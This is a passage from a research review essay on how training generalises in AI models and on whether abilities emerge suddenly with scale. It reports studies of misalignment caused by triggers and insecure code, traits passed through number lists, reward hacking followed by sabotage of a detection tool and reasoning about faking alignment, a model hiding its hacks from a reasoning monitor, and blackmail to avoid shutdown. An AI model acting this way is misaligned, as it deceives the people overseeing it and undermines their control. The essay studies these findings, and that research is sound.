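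In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger word. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a developer who did not know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

Owain Evans, who led the research, gives more examples in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. After small changes to their training data, models suggested stealing cargo from ships and put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party. Evans argues that even rare misbehaviour matters in a popular chatbot. If a chatbot had a billion monthly users and one in a thousand encountered misbehaviour, that would be a million people a month.

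Researchers did not predict this propensity, and the training did not target it. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. Few claims about emergence have been checked this way, although rating a result as surprising is not quite the same as failing to predict it.

Other groups have since found the effect with different data and models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports also produces it, even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a direction in a model's activations that was associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Increasing activation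 along this direction made the model misaligned, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment.

Training a model to give bad medical advice may make it harmful on other subjects because the examples fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful". Pretraining has already given the model a representation of harmful characters, so adopting the broader rule may take only a small adjustment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, the bad advice stayed confined to medicine only when training penalised changes to the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, the model learned the broader rule, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the parameters.

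### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A security expert could recognise the flaws in Betley and colleagues' code, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues transmitted traits through data that seemed unrelated to those traits. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded incorrectly formatted outputs and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the "student", on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.

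The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction showed no comparable change. The researchers also used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for a student trained on numbers from a normal teacher.

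The preference did not carry over when the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, so the numbers did not contain a message that any reader could decode. The preference also usually failed to carry over when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For some input, let J be the table of rates at which the outputs change as each parameter rises. The teacher's output has then shifted by about JΔ. If the student trains to match that output, with squared error as the loss and η as the learning rate, its first step is

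ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step and Δ is positive when the step moves the student in the teacher's direction. It equals η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. So for any input, a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher overall, and it usually brings them closer.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models that multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. Acquiring a trait raises the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1, so on the unrelated input (1, 2) its output is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output, for one step with a learning rate of 0.1, raises its weights by 0.05 and 0.10. If the input (2, 0) stands for a question about owls, the student's answer rises by 0.1 towards the teacher's, which rose by 0.6, although the student never trained on that question. In a large network with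 different starting values, the same parameter may play a very different role, so matching the teacher's numbers may not transfer the trait.

The theorem doesn't prove that the owl result had to happen, because it covers only one small step and real fine-tuning takes many. The result matters in practice because developers often train models on the output of other models. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' removes documents based on their words, and the owl data contained no relevant words. Developers would also need to know which model produced the data and what traits it had.

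### A reward that fits two goals

In reinforcement learning, developers can write exactly the reward they want and still get an agent that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, and is rewarded only for getting the coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right of the level.

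The researchers trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its capability but applied it to the wrong goal, since getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward throughout training.

As a control, the researchers varied how often the coin appeared somewhere other than the end of the level during training. Placing it randomly in as few as 2% of the levels made the agent noticeably better at going for the coin. This remedy is easy to apply, but a developer must first suspect that the agent might be confusing the coin with the end of the level.

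Another of their games rewarded the agent for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, so picking them up was always useful. When the researchers provided many keys and few chests, the agent collected far more keys than it could use. It had learned to pursue a means to the reward, and a developer could find this harder to anticipate than the effect of a coin that never moves.

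### When a model learns to cheat

In CoinRun, the agent could earn the reward only by getting the coin. Many graders for language models are less reliable. For example, a model can hack its reward by writing code that makes the tests stop early and report success, because a program that grades code by running tests may give it full marks.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) investigated what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, took a pretrained model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

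The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it became more misaligned on all the other tests, although no reward had depended on those behaviours. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

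The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model cheated as much as before, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. As with the insecure code written for a security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, training rewarded the same behaviour, but that behaviour no longer counted as a betrayal.

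*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms parts of this result. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because the researchers did not choose which runs would discover a cheat, and those runs may have differed in other ways. The test of inoculation prompts provides stronger evidence. Models trained with these prompts cheated but had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

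The researchers also tried to achieve the same thing by training a model, before reinforcement learning, on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even when the researchers argued with it, and it judged its own cheating more favourably. But the belief did not prevent it from becoming misaligned after it learned to cheat, so a developer who relied on the model's stated beliefs would have wrongly expected the documents to work.

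Inoculation prompts may not remove the problem entirely either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers, so a model might pass a standard test and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its original training.

### A penalty in the wrong place

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which developers, unlike the researchers in these experiments, did not know exactly which rewards they were using. Their penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

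According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

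In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore likely caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model. A developer watching only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers use that text to check for problems, but it may be getting less informative even without such mistakes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on monitoring activations directly, partly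 because of the loss of this evidence.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

If training can spread bad behaviour well beyond the examples, developers might hope to spread good behaviour in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this after alarming test results in 2025. In one of the test's fictional scenarios, an AI system working for a company learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes resorted to blackmail.

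The researchers concluded that the main cause was probably a gap in the safety training, rather than training that had rewarded this behaviour by mistake. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat conversations, without the tools that an agent uses to send emails or run programs. They suggest that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

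They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the test, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
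| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The small effect in the second row is surprising because every example showed the AI resisting the same kind of temptation as in the test. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice data was the least like the test, since the AI only advised someone about a problem and never had to act, but it worked as well as 28 times as much data from dilemmas similar to the test.

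Much of the benefit depended on the quality of the advice. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft an answer and then rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. They tried many versions before finding this step, and it would have been hard to guess beforehand that it mattered more than the choice of situations.

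Another disadvantage of training on dilemmas like the test was that it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits that covered a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never used blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A developer who trains a model directly on a warning sign may therefore remove the sign without fixing most of the underlying problem.

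The researchers also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, with no conversations to imitate. With the best mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

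Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly that earlier documents can change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on different descriptions of how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. In principle, developers could choose which of the many rules fitting their examples a model learns by first training it on documents that explain what the examples are meant to teach.

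These results seem to conflict with Lindsey's judgement, in December 2026, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Lindsey is describing what usually happens, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best on particular tests. They also had many failures, and their table shows how ineffective an obvious approach can be. They don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if the training tasks encourage it, and they say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

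Some hopeful evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

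All ten problems had public tests, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. *Returning to ARC* is more pessimistic about problems that developers cannot test for in this way. It describes current methods as "only very crude tools to control how models generalize" and gives an explicit guess of a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

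## Comparing models of different sizes: do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers seldom retrain a large model with one thing changed, but they often train the same design at several sizes. Comparisons between these models led to the claim that some abilities are missing from small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If that is right, a developer who finds no dangerous ability in a small model has learned little about whether a larger one will have one. The claim rests on graphs of test scores, and much of the dispute is about whether the jumps in those graphs come from the models or from how researchers score and sample them.

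### The first graphs

Wei and colleagues collected test results from several families of language models. Their graphs plot test scores against the amount of computation used in training, with each step along the horizontal axis marking a tenfold increase. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt.

One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models of several smaller sizes scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models did not reach that point until 68 billion parameters, so the size at which arithmetic appears differs between model families.

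It also depends on how good a score has to be. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives figures from Ganguli and colleagues for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Most of the improvement came between the last two sizes, but they are thirteenfold apart with no model in between, so these figures cannot show whether the rise was sudden or steady.

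Wei and colleagues discuss Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing would score 50%, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better when its prompt contained one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the failure came from the model's architecture, which reads text only from left to right, or from its training objective. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later scored well above chance. Its training used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3's.

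This is better evidence of unpredictability than most, because GPT-3's developers published their explanation before anyone knew the result. They may still have been partly right, since a model that reads in both directions might have passed the test at a smaller size.

Models differ in more than size. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in the BIG-Bench collection, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance, but a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, less than half the size of either, did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, including more code and more languages, and from splitting numbers into separate digits. Nobody has tested each difference separately, because the training runs would cost too much.

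### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model's probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. An answer has L tokens, and the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

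accuracy ≈ p^L

The researchers compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to change, add or remove to correct the answer. On average, this is about L × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two scores behave very differently:

| Probability of getting each token right | Completely correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
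| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by one from each row to the next. The share of completely correct answers rises by only about 3 percentage points between the first two rows, but by 42 points between the last two. On a graph of that share, the model would seem to have learned the task suddenly.

A short test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.3, a model has about a 78% chance of getting none of 100 questions completely right, even though its true accuracy is about 240 times that of picking five digits at random.

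Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way. They usually give full credit when the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and no credit otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four models of increasing size assign the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. Their scores on that question are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls smoothly from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16.

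Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers counted, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the improvement looked much smoother. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts, although the researchers acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent.

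They also examined the published BIG-Bench results. Of 39 scoring methods, at most five showed possible jumps. Exact matching and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used these two methods, because common methods produce more results of every kind. The researchers' point about chance is stronger. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about ten model families make nearly 90,000 combinations, and some would probably show a jump by luck.

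Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps reported in language models. The researchers themselves say that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

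### Objections to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they considered exact matching at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose one option. This argument is not decisive, because multiple-choice grading also has a cutoff. To settle the question, researchers need to look for jumps in continuous scores.

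Researchers also disagree about which score matters. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo defends partial credit, and the article notes that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Jason Wei replies that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The survey also criticises edit distance, because an answer of 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has just one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

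Which score is better depends on what it is used for. Partial credit helps a researcher looking for early signs of progress, but someone who relies on the model usually needs the whole task done. Suppose breaking into a network takes 20 steps, and the model must get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of breaking in rises from about 1% to 36%. The network's owner then faces a much higher risk, even though the model improved smoothly on each step.

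The survey also makes several statistical objections. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis to show that small models do better than chance, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The survey is right that this rise is large, but the graph does show that the smaller models' accuracy was not zero. The survey also notes that the paper reports no error bounds or statistical tests for how well its formula fits. With only four GPT-3 models, it is hard to establish either a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

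The survey calls the paper's cutoff for a possible jump in BIG-Bench too strict. The paper divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model to the next and, according to the survey, counts only results above 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would give 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. This makes the count of five scoring methods less reliable, but the count from Wei's list, which did not use the cutoff, was similar, at four.

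Some of the survey's counterexamples are weaker than they look. It cites jumps in French–English translation under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can also change sharply. BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

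### Thresholds in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and ran 12 English and Chinese tests at regular points during training.

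On each test, models of all three sizes scored about the same at a given loss. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which used exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Another 28 models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed near chance on these four tests.

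Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with continuous scores. The average probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat and then started to rise at about the same loss. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that always answers A with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues' models scored below 0.75 only after their loss fell below the threshold.

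They make the same criticism of the mirage paper, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to Brier scores. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks. But they had to guess how the paper had scaled its scores, so this criticism is less certain than their own measurements.

These results are good evidence that some thresholds don't come from the scoring. They don't show that models master exams all at once, because although the curve bent sharply at the threshold, the scores climbed gradually after it.

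The figure of 2.2 also applies only to models trained on the same data and number of tokens, since both affect the loss. The survey cites Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found two models with matching loss on text but very different abilities after a change in the data. It also describes how Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. Their models began to learn the biographies abruptly as the models grew or as the share of biographies rose, and the jump also appeared in the loss on biographies.

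### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most graphs of ability against model size include only one training run at each size. But the result can also depend on the seed, a number that determines the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Researchers can reuse the seed to repeat a run exactly, or change only the seed to see how much the results vary by chance.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two tasks, using 250 random seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, a network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and wrote out the sequence from one to the other. In the addition task, it added long numbers, writing the answer backwards with markers showing which digits belonged together. The researchers tested the counting networks on sequences of length 60 after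 training on lengths up to 30, and the addition networks on sums of length 40 after training on lengths up to 35.

At many sizes, nearly all the networks either mostly solved the longer problems or mostly failed, and only the random seed determined which. As the addition networks grew, the share that succeeded and the average score of the successful ones rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

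An invented example shows how a gradual change can look like a jump. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success rises over four sizes:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many networks | 13.5% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one network of each size has about a 40% chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, which would look like a sudden new ability at the third size. There is also about a 23% chance that some network will fail even though a smaller one succeeded. In the real counting results, Zhao and colleagues found that with the same data and settings, some seeds gave a sharp jump and others gave nearly a straight line.

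The addition networks still split into two groups when the researchers measured the largest loss on any token of each correct answer, a quantity that changes continuously as a network improves. The split therefore did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

Abilities did require a minimum size. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the lengths used in training but never learned to count beyond them, however wide the networks were. On the addition task, very successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers, but success became the most common result only at a larger size. Someone who trained one network per size would therefore probably overestimate the smallest size that can learn the task.

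Luck can even make bigger networks look worse. As the counting networks became wider, their average score fell for a while because fewer of them succeeded, then rose again. The successful networks kept improving throughout.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture, but only 20 times for some mixtures with the larger model.

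When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most versions of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored about 25% or higher. The larger model reached this level consistently at 10%.

The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss formed one smooth group, so it did not show which versions had learned to take the exam.

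A score near zero is worse than guessing, so those versions were failing to give an answer in the required form. The experiment is mainly evidence that luck affects whether a model learns the format, and weaker evidence that luck affects whether it acquires knowledge. The models had also known the format before the researchers disrupted them, and relearning a skill may differ from learning it for the first time.

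In a third experiment, chance affected which rule a network learned. Small language models practised turning statements into questions, using examples that fit both the English rule of moving the main auxiliary verb to the front and an incorrect rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Six-layer networks applied a single rule more consistently, so most scored 100%, but some applied the wrong rule and scored zero.

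### Luck in ordinary pretraining

The random seed seems to affect scores on broad tests much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of the openly available Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss had briefly spiked.

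Models with similar scores did not always give the same answers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, agreement between pairs of models was about 0.5, so two models could get the same number of questions right but differ on which ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. The choice of seed may matter less for large models in this respect, but nobody has trained a model of commercial size hundreds of times to find out.

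*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the same five sizes of Pythia, also with ten seeds each, but tested narrower skills. In one task, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply the missing token. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier in training on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

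The researchers tracked a continuous score, the probability a model gave to the correct token. It stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies of the model, typically 1,000 training steps apart. To find the cause, they looked at attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that something inside the model had changed quickly.

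These skills were simple, and none of the models had more than 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues also measured most jumps with a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would look smoother. This helps reconcile their results with the stable test scores in *PolyPythias*, and it fits the quantization model, in which many small jumps add up to a smooth loss.

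Averages over many different models look even smoother. The survey describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of openly available models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. They found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 tests. But these models differ in data and design as well as size. If each model family crossed a threshold at a different size, the combined curve would hide the thresholds.

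### Abrupt, unpredicted and untargeted

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula explains many reported jumps but not all of them, because some remain under continuous scores. It is also misleading to give a single size at which an ability appears, because that size changes with the data, the length of training, the scoring and the seed. It is more accurate to say that larger models are more likely to have the ability, sometimes with a minimum size below which no model has it.

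An abrupt change can still be predictable. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern: if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they help the model predict "B". They form quickly during training, and their appearance coincides with a sharp improvement in learning from the prompt. Yet *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a simple formula to the number of training steps before they appear:

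U = e^α × B^β × C^γ

Here B is the number of text samples in each training step and C is the length of each sample in tokens. In runs repeated with three seeds, β was about −0.47 and γ about −0.59, so doubling B cuts the number of steps by about 28% and doubling C cuts it by about a third. The formula accounted for about 97% of the variation (R² = 0.968). This shows that a sudden change can follow a regular pattern, although forecasting new runs is harder than fitting finished ones.

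But a smooth curve may not help forecasters much. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper does not explain which scores will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

Neither kind of evidence shows whether developers trained for an ability. Success at arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly both in the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained specifically to add and in GPT-3, which its developers trained to predict text.

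## Forecasts checked against later models

An ability that appears abruptly would worry developers less if they could forecast which model will have it. Fitting a curve to finished training runs is fairly easy, so the best evidence comes from forecasts tested on models that were left out of the fit. These forecasts have been accurate for training loss but mixed for test scores. Abilities that small models lack entirely are the hardest to forecast, though researchers have made some progress.

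### How a loss scaling law works

A loss scaling law is a formula that relates the size of a training run to the loss it reaches. Researchers fit it to small runs and use it to forecast larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most common form in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers choose E, A, B, α and β to match measured losses.

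Training takes about 6ND computing operations. Suppose α and β are both 0.3. A developer with ten times as much computing does best to multiply both N and D by √10, or about 3.2, which divides each of the two extra terms by about 1.41. The loss above the floor therefore falls by 29% with each tenfold increase in computing. If the floor is 1.70 and a run of 10²⁰ operations has a loss of 2.70, larger runs would reach these losses:

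| Computing operations | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.70 | 2.41 | 2.20 | 2.05 | 1.95 |

Someone who had trained only the first three models could forecast the loss of the other two. The loss falls by 0.29 and then by 0.21, which is 71% as much. If that ratio holds, the next two drops should be about 0.15 and 0.10.

Small measurement errors cause larger forecast errors as the forecast extends further from the data. If the second measurement were too high by 0.01, the same calculation would put the floor at about 1.48 instead of 1.70, and the forecast for 10²⁴ operations would be about 0.04 too low. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice when they fitted the law to several separate samples of runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors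 varied greatly.

Lourie and colleagues also explain why scaling laws often seem to break down in small models. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four settings has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Badly tuned small models can make the scaling curve look too steep or hide it. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 settings it was visible, and with 256 it gave accurate forecasts for models of up to 268 million parameters.

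Such a thorough search is practical only because small models take little compute to train. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the parameters, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of a commercial model. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a set of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing and c is the floor on the loss, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. The forecast was very accurate.

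OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python programs. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers assumed that, for a group of problems, the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of computing:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^−k

Suppose the average negative natural log of the pass rate is 2 for a small model and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The geometric mean pass rate is e^−2, or 14%, for the small model, and rises to 37%, 61% and 78% for models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute. OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training.

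The researchers left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They published a graph for one group, and the forecast for that group was very accurate. They reported that the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

The formula does not work for a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The forecasts therefore show that OpenAI could predict improvement in an ability that smaller models already had, but they are not evidence that it could predict a new one. OpenAI also reports a trend that failed to continue on a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending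 it would have produced a forecast in the wrong direction.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or total training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecasts. The company wrote that it hoped that registering such predictions before large training runs would become "a common goal in the field".

### Why test scores are harder to forecast

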